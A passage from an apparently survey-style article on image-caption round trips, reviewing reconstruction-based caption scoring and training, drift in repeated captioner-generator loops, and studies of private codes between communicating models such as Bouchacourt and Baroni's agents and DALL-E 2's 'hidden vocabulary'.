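$$\log p(x\mid y)+\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(x,y)+\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

so it favours pairs that are common as well as pairs whose members give a lot of information about each other. BLIP's ordinary caption loss plays much the same role in the joint training.

CIDEr can fall without the captions becoming false. The spaniel caption may be accurate and still share few phrases with the human ones. Training also differed from testing, because BLIP passed on blends of words during training but had to output actual words during testing. The pair of models that swap "cat" and "dog" is the extreme case of a code that works for a generator but fails for people, and nothing in the reconstruction loss rules it out.

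### From a good redrawing to mutual understanding

Written out in steps, Li and colleagues' argument is roughly this:

1. If a caption keeps an image's content and a generator draws what the caption describes, the new image will resemble the original.
2. Among several captions of one image, those with closer redrawings are better descriptions.
3. A close redrawing is therefore evidence that content has passed from one model to the other.
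4. Two models that can pass content to each other in this way understand each other.

The experiments bear on the second step, where they establish a correlation within one pair of models. Even two models that communicated terribly would have a best caption out of ten, and it would probably be a bit better than average. Whether the pair understand each other depends on how good the redrawings are in absolute terms, so the criterion needs a threshold for "similar", which Li and colleagues don't set. They also don't say how close an unrelated photograph of the same sort of scene would come to the original.

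Almost any sensible scorer might also improve on a random pick from ten captions. Li and colleagues show in their appendices that the gain doesn't depend on one way of sampling, since it was 4.4 points on NoCaps with one alternative method and 5.0 with another, and that it becomes large once there are about five captions to choose from. But the baseline is a random pick each time. The appendices don't include a comparison with a more direct way of ranking the same captions, such as CLIP's similarity between photograph and caption.

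Bahng and colleagues later made such comparisons. On DetailCaps-4870, a benchmark of long captions graded by three commercial vision-language models, they measured how often different scorers put two captions in the same order as the grades did. Redrawing the image and comparing it with the original matched the grades' order 56.5% of the time, against 51.7% for CLIP's direct similarity and 54.3% for HPSv2, a scorer trained on human preferences. Redrawing therefore adds something that CLIP's similarity lacks, at least for long captions, though none of these scorers did much better than chance. On GenAI-Bench, where people had rated how well generated images fit their prompts, redrawing scored 52.5%, while VQAScore, which just has a vision-language model judge whether the image shows what the text says, scored 64.1%.

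They also tried Winoground, a set of 400 puzzles, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. To solve a puzzle, a scorer must match each image to the right caption and each caption to the right image. The round trip solved 13.5% of them and the larger VQAScore model 44.8%. Random scores would solve one in six, or about 17%, so the round trip did no better than chance. A redrawing may contain the right objects but fail to show which one is acting on which.

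### Many images fit one caption

The first step of the argument, that a good caption and a good generator yield a similar image, is also doubtful. *CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026) calls the mapping between images and text "inherently many-to-many". The caption "A black car parked on the side of the road" is true of many photographs, and each photograph has many other true captions. A generator can therefore follow the caption exactly and still draw a different car on a different road.

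A caption carries far less information than the image it describes. BLIP's captions had at most 30 words. Even if it could choose each word freely from a vocabulary of 30,000, a caption would carry no more than roughly 450 bits (30 × log₂ 30,000). An uncompressed colour image of 512 by 512 pixels takes about 6.3 million bits. Photographs compress well, but not to anywhere near 450 bits, so the generator has to make up nearly all the detail. On ordinary scenes, its guesses will often be right. If most kitchens on the web have white cupboards, the generator will tend to draw them that way, and the redrawing will match a typical kitchen even when the caption leaves out the colour of the cupboards.

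This makes both high and low scores hard to interpret. In one example from Bahng and colleagues, the caption is "a red bird is next to a blue berry" and the two candidate images show a red bird and a blue bird. The generator correctly drew a red bird, but in a standard centred pose that looked more like the picture of the blue bird, so the round trip selected the wrong image. In another example, the caption "Broccoli soup" scored higher than "Two bowls of soup with broccoli and a spoon on a napkin" because the generator drew the longer one badly. Averaging over several redrawings helps, since some of these errors come from the random starting noise, but the benefit levelled off at around five redrawings.

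One reply is to require only that the redrawn image be "semantically equivalent" to the original, meaning that it serves equally well for answering questions. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*. A captioner describes the original, the generator Qwen-Image redraws it from the caption, and a separate vision-language model, the judge, answers benchmark questions from the redrawn image. The caption's score is the judge's accuracy, so a car redrawn facing the other way lowers the score only if a question depends on its direction.

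Some of their results, in percent:

| Image given to the judge | General questions (MMBench) | Reading text (OCRBench) | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 68.5 | 36.5 | 52.3 |
| Redrawn from Qwen3-VL-32B's caption | 80.7 | 30.6 | 23.7 | 43.7 |
| Redrawn from BLIP's caption | 66.9 | 7.0 | 19.1 | 28.2 |

With a modern captioner, the round trip preserves nearly everything that MMBench asks about, but the judge loses more than half of its ability to read text in the image. The word "similar" in Li and colleagues' criterion does not capture this difference. The figures also show how much the round trip has improved since BLIP. The high scores call for some caution, because the judge can evidently answer some MMBench questions from very little information. Even Show and Tell, a captioner from 2015, got 41.8 on MMBench.

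Tang and colleagues note that a redrawing may be simpler than the original and so easier for the judge. They also note that the score depends on the generator and the judge as well as the caption, and that nobody has yet checked it against human opinions of the captions. The generator, the judge and the top captioner all belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which might favour Qwen's captions, although a model from the InternVL family scored within 0.3 points of the top captioner. Tang and colleagues claim only that a caption passes when its redrawing can replace the original for the chosen models and tasks, and don't present this as understanding between captioner and generator.

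### The judge is also a model

In Li and colleagues' main set-up, Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, and CLIP's image encoder then measures how close the redrawing is to the photograph. If CLIP doesn't encode some detail, the redrawing may omit it and the similarity score may not reflect the omission.

Li and colleagues also ran the ranking with DINO, which learned from images without captions and so can't have picked up CLIP's biases from web text. Closer redrawings still went with better captions, so the correlation is unlikely to be a quirk of CLIP. The test still depends on the model used to compare the images, though, because DINO's training also determines which differences between images count.

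Training a captioner to produce better redrawings can make it better or worse at conveying what is in an image, depending on which of several reasonable similarity measures is used. Krestenitis and colleagues trained the same small captioner three times, each time with a different measure. They tested the captions on CapsBench, where a language model answers yes-or-no questions about an image from its caption alone. The captioner scored 69.7 before this training. Its score rose to 72.1 with DreamSim, which is designed to match people's judgments of which images look alike, and to 71.2 with CLIP, but fell to 64.1 with LPIPS, which responds mainly to visual structure.

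People can judge the redrawings instead. *ScaleCap* (2025), which introduces a captioning method, reports a test in which the generator FLUX redrew 50 images from captions by three systems, and 25 volunteers ranked the redrawings by how similar they were to the originals. The volunteers favoured redrawings from ScaleCap's captions over those from GPT-4o's and Qwen2-VL-72B's. A model still makes the redrawings, though, and *Redemption Score* (2025) points out that any metric based on redrawing inherits the generator's biases and failures.

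### Reconstruction as a measure of captions

Li and colleagues suggested that their finding could lead to ways of scoring captions without human-written references. *Redemption Score* credits Huang and colleagues with the first metric to do this by going from image to text and back to an image. One can then measure whether the resulting scores agree with people's judgments.

Cui, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Image Caption via Cycle-consistent Text-to-Image Generation*, compare the original with the redrawing by measuring pixel differences and the similarity of the two images' embeddings. They also detect the objects in both images, pair them up as well as possible, penalise missing ones, and compare the positions and depths of the pairs. On Flickr8k-Expert, where experts rated captions from 1 to 4, the rank correlation between their score and the ratings was 55.6 (out of 100).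 CLIP's direct similarity score reached 51.2, and a refined version of it, PAC-S, reached 54.3. The advantage is small and may not all come from redrawing, because Cui and colleagues use a small network, fitted to human judgements, to combine their measurements.

Others have used redrawing to look for what a caption leaves out. *RICO* (2025) calls ordinary captions "biased and lossy", meaning that they include things that are not in the image and omit things that are. Redrawing can expose both faults, since an invented hat will appear in the new picture and an omitted one will probably be missing. RICO uses FLUX to draw a new image from each caption, has GPT-4o compare it with the original, and revises the caption to fix the differences. *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* (2026) confirms that captions from a range of vision-language models lose information, and uses a measure of the loss to train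 better captioners.

The most ambitious version of the idea is a caption complete enough to replace the image. *Panoptic Captioning* (2025) pursues this goal and calls such captions an "equivalence bridge" between image and text. Its redrawing experiment is only an illustration with a few pictures, in which a generator placed a dog and a person's leg more accurately from the new captions than from rival ones. This is evidence that the new captions are fuller, but it doesn't show that they capture everything in the image. Tang and colleagues' average scores, 52.3 for originals and 43.7 for the best redrawings, are better evidence. They show a substantial loss even on a limited set of questions, though some of that loss comes from the generator rather than the caption.

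### Reconstruction as a training signal

Bahng and colleagues used reconstruction to produce training data. They took 7,600 detailed photographs and had 11 captioners describe each one. Stable Diffusion 3 redrew every caption, and DreamSim compared the redrawings with the originals. Whenever one caption led to a closer redrawing than another, they added the pair to a dataset and marked the better caption as preferred. They did the same in reverse with images from four generators, which brought the total to 866,000 pairs without any human labels.

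They then trained a fairly small network, CycleReward, to predict these preferences directly from an image and a text. For an image $x$ with preferred caption $y_i$ and rejected caption $y_j$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big)$$

where $r$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred caption scores much higher.

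On five sets of human preferences, the plain reconstruction score agreed with people 55% to 61% of the time. The version of CycleReward trained on both kinds of pair agreed 61% to 68% of the time. A network can do better than the score it learned from because a single redrawing is noisy, and training on hundreds of thousands of comparisons can average out much of the noise. Averaging several redrawings of the same caption still agreed with people less often than the network did, so the network seems to have learned something more general about which texts fit which images. People disagreed with the plain score about 40% of the time, which is a lot if a good redrawing is supposed to be what makes a description good.

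Training on the preferences also improved Qwen-VL-Chat, a vision-language model. Its score on a benchmark of detailed captions rose from 26.5 to 30.6, compared with 28.0 after training on preferences from GPT-4V. Bahng and colleagues describe their work as learning "alignment" between images and text, and say they don't aim to imitate human preferences. They don't claim that the captioners and the generator understand each other.

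CycleCap does without the stored dataset. For each of about 83,000 COCO photographs, a vision-language model writes eight captions, a generator redraws each one, and the similarity to the photograph becomes that caption's reward $R_i$. Each caption then gets an advantage relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $s_R$ its standard deviation. If the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.05, a caption with a reward of 0.70 has an advantage of 2. Training makes captions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The generator stays frozen throughout.

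| Qwen2-VL-7B after training with | CAPability | CapsBench | MMHal (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.5 | 74.2 | 3.85 |
| Bahng and colleagues' preferences | 70.6 | 74.3 | 3.95 |
| CycleCap, Stable Diffusion 3 as generator | 73.0 | 76.4 | 4.02 |
| CycleCap, FLUX as generator | 73.7 | 77.3 | 4.02 |

CAPability checks captions for details such as colours, counts and camera angle, and MMHal penalises answers that contain made-up details. The model's score for counting objects rose from 60.7 to 65.1 with Stable Diffusion 3.

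This result seems to contradict Li and colleagues' ablation, where training on reconstruction alone made BLIP's captions worse. Several differences could explain the disagreement. CycleCap passes real words to the generator instead of blends, and its penalty keeps the captions close to the model's usual English. CycleCap also prompts the captioner during training to write for a generator that will redraw the picture. The tests also differ. CIDEr gives higher scores to short captions that match what people wrote, whereas CapsBench and CAPability give higher scores to captions with more correct detail, which also helps a generator. The two results suggest that training on reconstruction tends to make captions more complete, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the captions are for.

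CycleCap's gains were also largely limited to image description. On general tests of visual question answering and reasoning, the trained models scored about the same as before, with small gains on some and small losses on others. Training a captioner to work better with a generator made it report more of the detail it could already recognize, with little sign that its recognition improved. Krestenitis and colleagues claim better captions and fewer invented details, but make no claim about mutual understanding.

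*CyCLeGen* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "understanding" again, but as the name of a task. CyCLeGen is a unified model with 1.5 billion weights, and its loop passes along a layout, which lists a box and a short description for each object. In one direction, the model reads a layout from an image and draws a new image from that layout. In the other, it draws an image from a layout and reads the layout back. The rewards combine a score for the image with a measure of how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones, so this method needs labelled layouts, unlike CycleCap.

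Shan and colleagues tested the model on captioning, which their reinforcement learning had not included. CIDEr was 37.5 for the starting model, 57.9 after supervised training on the loop and 66.5 after reinforcement learning on it. Reinforcement learning without the loop reached only 38.9. That is a strong result for the loop, but the version without it also lacked the reward for image similarity, so the comparison changes more than one thing. The model's other abilities improved unevenly. It found many more of the objects in an image, with recall rising from 51.6 to 71.1, but its average precision rose by less than a point, and its drawings followed their layouts only slightly better.

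Shan and colleagues call the model's ability to check its own drawings "introspection". The model reads a layout back from an image it has just drawn and compares that layout with the one it was given. Because the true layouts come from outside the model, a model that used a private code for the positions of objects would fail this check. A loop that compares only images with images, or captions with captions, has no such outside reference.

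## What happens when images and captions are exchanged many times

Small losses can add up over repeated rounds of describing and redrawing. Suppose a captioner and a generator together drop the main subject of a picture in 2% of rounds. After one round, 98% of pictures still have their subject, and few experiments would detect the difference. If each redrawn picture goes back to the captioner and lost subjects never return, about 82% of pictures (0.98¹⁰) still have their subject after ten rounds and about 13% (0.98¹⁰⁰) after a hundred.

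Lost subjects can return, because a generator may put a person in an empty room. Suppose a person appears in 0.5% of rounds that start without one and vanishes in 2% of rounds that start with one. The share of pictures with a person, p, then settles where losses equal gains, at 0.02p = 0.005(1 − p). This gives p = 20%, whether all of the first pictures showed a person or none did. The long-run share depends on the ratio of the two rates, which are both hard to detect in one round, so repeating the exchange shows which content a pair of models tends to produce.

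*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) treats such loops as Markov chains, processes in which each state depends only on the one before. A caption loop fits this definition because the generator receives only the latest caption. If the chain is ergodic, it settles into the same distribution of outputs from any starting point, but not every loop does this. Vats and colleagues didn't test caption loops, but when they repeatedly applied CycleGAN, a network that turns horses into zebras and back, the images settled into several separate groups.

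A captioner and a generator can lose all trace of the starting picture even when both work perfectly. Suppose both have learned the same collection of captioned images perfectly, so that the captioner samples captions from p(y | x) and the generator samples images from p(x | y). Start with a random image from the collection. The image and its caption together follow p(x, y), so the caption alone follows p(y), and a new image drawn from that caption follows p(x) again. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. If the loop can get from any image to any other, it eventually produces images in the same proportions as the collection, whichever image came first, so the later images are as varied as the collection. If a loop ends in a few stock scenes, the models must be producing typical outputs more often than they appear in the data, or fitting the data badly.

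### Where the loops end up

In a study published in *Patterns* in December 2025, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model. They ran 700 loops of 100 rounds each, using seven settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. The loops ended in only 12 dominant motifs, which Elgammal (2026), in *Visual elevator music*, describes as atmospheric cityscapes, grandiose buildings and pastoral landscapes. One loop began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents as military action loomed, and ended with a formal room with nobody in it.

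Increasing the randomness or using other pairs of models did not prevent this. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures kept changing after the hundredth round, but mostly from one of the familiar motifs to another. As Elgammal points out, nobody retrained the models during the runs, so repeated use alone caused the narrowing.

An earlier experiment found drift without a common destination. Conde, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence*, had GPT-4o describe images and DALL-E 3 redraw them. They started from 60 COCO photographs in six categories, such as people, trains and fire hydrants, and produced 40 generations from each. GPT-4o then checked whether the original kind of subject was still in the picture:

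| Generation | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images that still show the subject | 100% | 68.3% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 40.0% |

The loops had a net loss of about 3.7% of the remaining subjects per round up to generation 10 and about 1.8% per round after that, possibly because the subjects most easily lost disappeared early. People, trains and apples appeared in around 80% of the images in their loops, while fire hydrants appeared in only 28%. Toilets often disappeared while the bathroom remained. By generation 19, a photograph of a child with a frisbee on a beach had turned into an image of robed figures gathered under a cosmic mandala.

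Images from different loops were no more alike at the end than at the beginning, so Conde and colleagues conclude that the process diverges without converging to anything in particular. However, 95% of the loops had at least one temporarily stable stretch in which successive images were unusually similar. These stretches lasted about six rounds on average before the scene changed again.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Hintze and colleagues ran their loops more than twice as long, and a loop that stays on one scene for a while and then changes could still be moving toward a small set of common motifs. The studies also measured similarity differently. Conde and colleagues compared images with LPIPS, which scored two nearly identical bathrooms at only 0.51 and two unrelated pictures at 0.20. Two different cathedrals could easily count as unlike on that scale, even though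 they share a motif. But the wording of the descriptions didn't become more alike across loops either, so the measure is probably not the whole explanation. DALL-E 3 may tend toward different motifs, or more of them.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reported much faster stabilisation. In its loops about people showing various emotions, successive images generally had a CLIP similarity above 0.75 from the second round on. That is weak evidence of stability, because slow drift also makes successive images similar and pictures of emotional faces resemble one another anyway. Testing stability also requires comparing later images with the loop's starting point. In Conde's loops, adjacent images had an average LPIPS of 0.38, compared with 0.27 for images 39 rounds apart.

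*Learning How To Ask* (2024) suggests that a loop beginning with the words "a happy day" drifts because every new picture adds details that the next caption picks up, whereas a loop beginning with an image stays constrained. Conde's loops began with photographs and drifted anyway. This would be expected if the photograph is used only to produce the first caption and has no influence after that.

### Which combinations survive

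Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, used the loop to measure how strongly a system connects two concepts. They combined 150 common concepts into 11,175 pairs, such as a cow and a Coke. For each pair they tested, a language model wrote a short description of the two together on a white background, DALL-E 3 drew it, GPT-4o described the drawing in detail, and the exchange went on for five rounds. A language model checked every description for both concepts. The co-occurrence frequency of concepts A and B is

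$$F(A,B)=\frac{1}{rn}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I_{i,j}(A,B)$$

where r is the number of times the game is repeated, n is the number of rounds, and $I_{i,j}$ is 1 if the description from round j of game i contains both concepts and 0 if it doesn't. With three games of five rounds, a pair that appears in 12 of the 15 descriptions scores 0.8.

Even a single concept disappeared or changed within five rounds in 26.4% of cases, or about 6% per round. Of 400 pairs, 246 broke down, though the cow and the Coke stayed together. In one game the captioner described a cow as a pig, and in another the generator drew a balloon instead of a cherry.

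The number of broken pairs is weak evidence about connections between concepts. If each concept in a pair independently had a 26.4% chance of being lost, 1 − 0.736² ≈ 46% of pairs would break down in a single game. The observed share was higher, at 61.5%, but it counts any pair that failed at least once in three games. Changing the combination gives better evidence. When Zhao and colleagues asked for various concepts displayed on a television screen, 74.0% broke down. This fell to 42.7% when they added cartoon style, an intermediate concept that made the others more usual on a television.

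They then played the game with systems from two other companies, StepFun and Alibaba's Qwen. Across the 400 pairs, the co-occurrence frequencies correlated at 0.506 between OpenAI and StepFun, 0.475 between OpenAI and Qwen, and 0.503 between StepFun and Qwen. OpenAI's frequencies had almost no correlation with the concepts' similarity in CLIP's embeddings (0.046) and a slightly negative correlation with their visual similarity (−0.178). Zhao and colleagues take these results as a sign of consistent connections across systems and relate them to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

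A correlation of 0.5 means that one system's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in another's. The true correlation may be higher, since scores based on 15 descriptions per pair are quite noisy. It is hard to compare with the correlations for the similarity measures, which used only the 246 broken pairs. Leaving out every pair with a perfect score narrows the range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation.

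The 0.5 correlation could also arise because all three generators draw some of the same concepts badly. If they all draw cherries badly, for example, every pair with a cherry will score low in all three systems, and the scores will correlate even if the systems share no connections between cherries and other concepts. One could check this by predicting each pair's score from the average scores of its two concepts, subtracting the prediction, and correlating the remainders across systems. The 400 pairs include each concept about five times on average, so the existing data might be enough for a first attempt.

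### Drift within unified models

Repetition can also separate models that look equally good after one round. Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Telephone Game*, tested seven systems. Five were unified models that use one network for both tasks, one passed its features to a separate diffusion model, and one was LLaVA with Stable Diffusion XL, the pair that Hintze and colleagues used. The loops started from 400 images and their captions, half from NoCaps and half from DOCCI, a collection with long, detailed descriptions. At each generation g, they measured the average similarity S(g) to the starting item, and then averaged over all G generations:

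$$\mathrm{MCD}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}S(g)$$

MCD stands for "mean cumulative drift", although a higher value means less drift.

When the loop started from a caption, later captions from the best models, BAGEL and BLIP3-o, began at a similarity of 0.70 to 0.75 to the original caption and ended around 0.60. VILA-U's fell below 0.50. In a second test, an object detector checked whether each new image still contained what the first prompt had asked for. First-generation scores were above 0.8, and above 0.95 for the stronger models, but VILA-U and the small version of Janus lost more than half of their scores within a few generations. Scores for positions and for matching colours to the right objects fell fastest. Show-o scored close to BAGEL for two generations, then fell behind.

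LLaVA with Stable Diffusion XL kept the named objects comparatively well but scored poorly on overall similarity. This fits the stock scenes that Hintze and colleagues got from the same pair, if the surroundings are lost before the main subjects. It also suggests that putting both abilities into one network doesn't guarantee stability, since the two separate models kept objects better than some unified ones did. The comparison is rough because the systems also differ in size and image resolution. People's rankings of the models agreed closely with MCD, but they judged only single captions and single images, so their rankings don't confirm the later drift.

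Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LatentUMM* that the internal representations of unified models move further from their starting point at each step, even when the models use one shared space for text and images. They attribute this to the separate mappings into and out of that space, which ordinary training does not coordinate.

Training can reduce the drift. In *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*, Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026) trained each half of the unified model Janus-Pro-1B on the outputs of the other half that it handled worst. The retrained model stayed more consistent over repeated cycles of drawing and describing, but its average score on nine image-understanding benchmarks rose by only 0.7 points. The training rewarded consistency with the source, which a model can evidently learn without getting much better at answering questions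 about pictures.

### Shared concepts, or shared data and lost information

When loops built from different models end in the same scenes, the models may share concepts, or they may have learned from similar pictures and lost information in every exchange. The second explanation assumes less. Elgammal notes that people also lose details when they write a caption or draw from one, so only the most stable elements survive many changes of medium.

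Vats and colleagues were inspired by Alvin Lucier's *I Am Sitting in a Room* (1969). The composer recorded his voice, played the recording into the room and recorded it again, and repeated this until tones set by the room's shape had replaced his words. Two rooms of the same shape would produce much the same tones without sharing any concepts or understanding of speech. Data can produce agreement in a similar way, because by the Gibbs argument any two pairs of models that fit the same collection well will end up producing images in the same proportions.

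The readings overlap, since models learn their concepts from training data, and Zhao and colleagues attribute strong connections to combinations that were frequent in training. But a loop mainly measures what models tend to mention and draw, so neither a broken loop nor a shared end point is good evidence of whether two models share a concept. For example, a captioner that leaves out a prime minister may still recognise one when asked.

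Testing longer captions would help separate the explanations, and two studies already offer some evidence. Conde and colleagues let GPT-4o write up to 1,000 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues asked for every detail, yet main subjects still disappeared in both studies. Short captions therefore can't be the only cause. They could still matter for Stable Diffusion XL, which in its standard form reads only the first 77 tokens of a prompt.

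Another control is to let the vision-language model see the original image throughout, as in *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026). The model directs a generator over several turns, until it signals that the drawing is close enough or the turns run out. Because it can correct early omissions, a detail still missing at the end is probably one that the model missed or the generator couldn't draw.

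Having people describe the images would show how much of the loss comes from converting between images and text. Conde and colleagues expect that a chain of people would at least still produce an animal if it started with one, but they did not test this. Their own examples include medieval drawings of elephants, made from written descriptions, that look very little like elephants. A fair test would replace only the captioner with people and hold them to the same caption length. If those loops still ended in empty palaces and night-time cityscapes, the likely cause would be the image generator's bias toward such scenes.

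Models trained on different data would be the most informative control, because swapping one web-trained captioner for another changes the training data too little. An experimenter could train one pair of models on a collection full of harbours and another on a collection full of kitchens, with no pictures in common. If each pair drifted towards the scenes most common in its own collection, training data would explain where the exchanges end up. If both pairs kept and lost the same combinations of objects, even after allowing for how often each combination occurred in training, training data would be a poor explanation. The experimenter would then still have to rule out the possibility that some objects are harder to draw.

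## Agreement that does not come from shared concepts

Two neural networks can agree about images almost perfectly while ignoring what the images show. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found this in two small networks that learned to communicate by playing a game. The networks were far simpler than current models, and, unlike most captioners and generators, they trained together. The result is old, but it remains a very clear example of a private code, a set of signals that works between two systems and means little to anyone else.

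### A code that also works on noise

One agent, the sender, received two photographs, one marked as the target, and chose one of 100 symbols. The other agent, the receiver, got the symbol and the same photographs in random order, and guessed which was the target. Training rewarded both agents only for correct guesses. The photographs came from 463 categories, such as beavers and bayonets, and the two in a pair always belonged to different categories. An image-recognition network had turned each photograph into an embedding with plenty of information about its category, so the agents could have used their symbols as names for kinds of things.

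Bouchacourt and Baroni checked whether images that were similar for one agent were also similar for the other. In the 96 runs out of 100 where the agents learned to communicate, the similarities in their two sets of embeddings correlated at 0.98 on average. The correlation with the original embeddings was only 0.33. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the original embeddings but −0.27 for the sender and −0.59 for the receiver. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94 for the sender and 0.95 for the receiver. In the four failed runs, the correlation between the agents was only 0.39, but their embeddings stayed closer to the original ones.

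In a second version of the game, the receiver saw different photographs from the sender's, such as another beaver and another bayonet. This should have encouraged symbols for categories, but only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the best agents from each version on both versions, and on random numbers instead of image embeddings. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

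| Agents trained on | Same photographs | Different photographs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that the agents compared the two inputs. One symbol might have meant "the brighter one" and another "the darker one", which would work for noise as well as for pictures of beavers.

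Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the agents had extracted no information about categories. That is a little too strong, because agents trained on different photographs succeeded 83% of the time when sender and receiver had no picture in common. The agents must have communicated something typical of each category, perhaps a simple feature such as the brown of a beaver's fur. But the code clearly didn't need categories, and neither the agents' success nor the 0.98 match between them showed this.

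An experimenter can test whether two models' agreement comes from shared concepts by bringing in something from outside the pair. Bouchacourt and Baroni used the original image embeddings and noise inputs, but an experimenter could also replace one agent with a person or with a network from another training run. The risk of agreement without shared concepts is greatest when two models train together without human captions to keep their wording close to ordinary English.

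### Captions that machines follow better than people

Models trained separately can also communicate in a way that people can't follow. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used sets of ten nearly identical frames from the same video scene. The captioner ClipCap described one frame, and CLIP then had to pick it out of the ten by choosing the frame whose embedding was closest to the caption's. On 1,872 sets, CLIP was right 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% with captions written by people, where guessing would give 10%.

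They then gave both kinds of caption to people, on 1,044 of the sets:

| Who picked the frame | Caption by a person | Caption by ClipCap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP retriever | 16.3% | 50.0% |

The 50.0% is by design, because Dessì and colleagues chose equal numbers of sets that the retriever had got right and wrong. The 12.8% is surprising. One of ClipCap's captions was "A person holding a water bottle with a dog in it", which helps explain why people did little better than guessing.

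The retriever's preference may be partly due to style. The human captioners had seen all ten frames and focused on small differences, such as whether a backpack was barely visible. Their captions were about twice as long as ClipCap's and used more negation and more complicated sentences, which a network trained on web captions may handle badly. But style can't explain how the retriever got useful information from captions that were nearly useless to people. Those captions did more than help it rule out the frames furthest from the target. When the only alternatives were the two nearest frames, it still chose correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

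Both systems relied on CLIP's image encoder. ClipCap converts the encoder's embedding of a frame into words, and the retriever compares words with the encoder's embeddings of the frames. A change too slight for a person to notice might move the embedding enough to alter a word in the caption, and the retriever might then match that word to the right frame. When neighbouring frames served as targets in turn, ClipCap did write at least two different captions in 93.7% of cases. Dessì and colleagues note that they tested only one pair of systems and don't know how the retriever identified the right frames. Repeating the test with a retriever that has no CLIP component would show how much the shared encoder contributes.

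Newer models write descriptions that people can use. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe one of ten invented flags in up to five words of ordinary English. From these descriptions, people picked the right flag 85% of the time, and a second copy of GPT-4o picked it 97% of the time. The descriptions were evidently not in a private code, although this was an easier test than Dessì's because the flags differed from one another far more than neighbouring video frames do.

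The results diverged when GPT-4o had to invent a concise vocabulary and describe the flag in a single word. Without the definitions, people were right 43% of the time and the second copy of GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. The other three models, from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, scored between 24% and 48%. Many of the invented words in these games were blends such as "Snowswoop", so a reader could partly guess their meaning.

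GPT-4o's advantage as a receiver could reflect greater skill, since it also did best with plain English. But when the instructions discouraged ordinary English, receivers generally did best with a copy of the same model as the sender, if they had not seen the sender's vocabulary. This was true even of Mistral's Pixtral, the weakest of the four with plain English. Two copies of one model, given the same ten images and similar instructions, are likely to invent similar words. They share all their weights, so this is an extreme case of two systems agreeing because they have parts in common.

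### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL-E 2

The best-known claim that an image generator has a private code comes from *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (Daras and Dimakis, 2022). DALL-E 2 often produced gibberish when its pictures included text, and Daras and Dimakis fed some of this gibberish back as prompts. A picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, contained the words "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais". When used as prompts, the first produced pictures of vegetables and the second produced birds. Another string produced insects about half the time, and combining it with the bird words sometimes produced birds eating insects. Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that the method often failed and that reliable examples were hard to find.

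Others quickly disputed the claim. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes the researcher Benjamin Hilton, who found that adding "3D render" to the insect prompt produced sea creatures and rocks. His best guess was "random chance". The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* points out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the Latin name of a family of birds. DALL-E 2 split words into tokens, so a made-up word could pick up associations from real ones. The generator also had to draw something for every prompt because it had no way to reject one.

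In an informal control, AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* gave DALL-E 2 the string "wltlttf", which had not come from the model's own pictures. It also produced a recognisable and fairly consistent set of pictures, so consistency alone can't distinguish a vocabulary from random letters. The post still suggests that some of the gibberish may be meaningful, because "Te at Ecnge", text from a picture of tea leaves, produced pictures of tea when used as a prompt.

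A proper test would have given DALL-E 2 gibberish from many of its pictures, mixed with random strings, and had people match the resulting images to the original prompts without knowing which strings were which. Outsiders can no longer run this test because OpenAI has withdrawn DALL-E 2. Even a reliable vocabulary would have been evidence about only one model. Daras and Dimakis thought that the strings probably worked because CLIP's text encoder placed them close to ordinary words such as "bird". If so, another generator with the same encoder might also draw birds from them, and the two would agree because they shared that encoder.

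### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two models' agreement exceeds what their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

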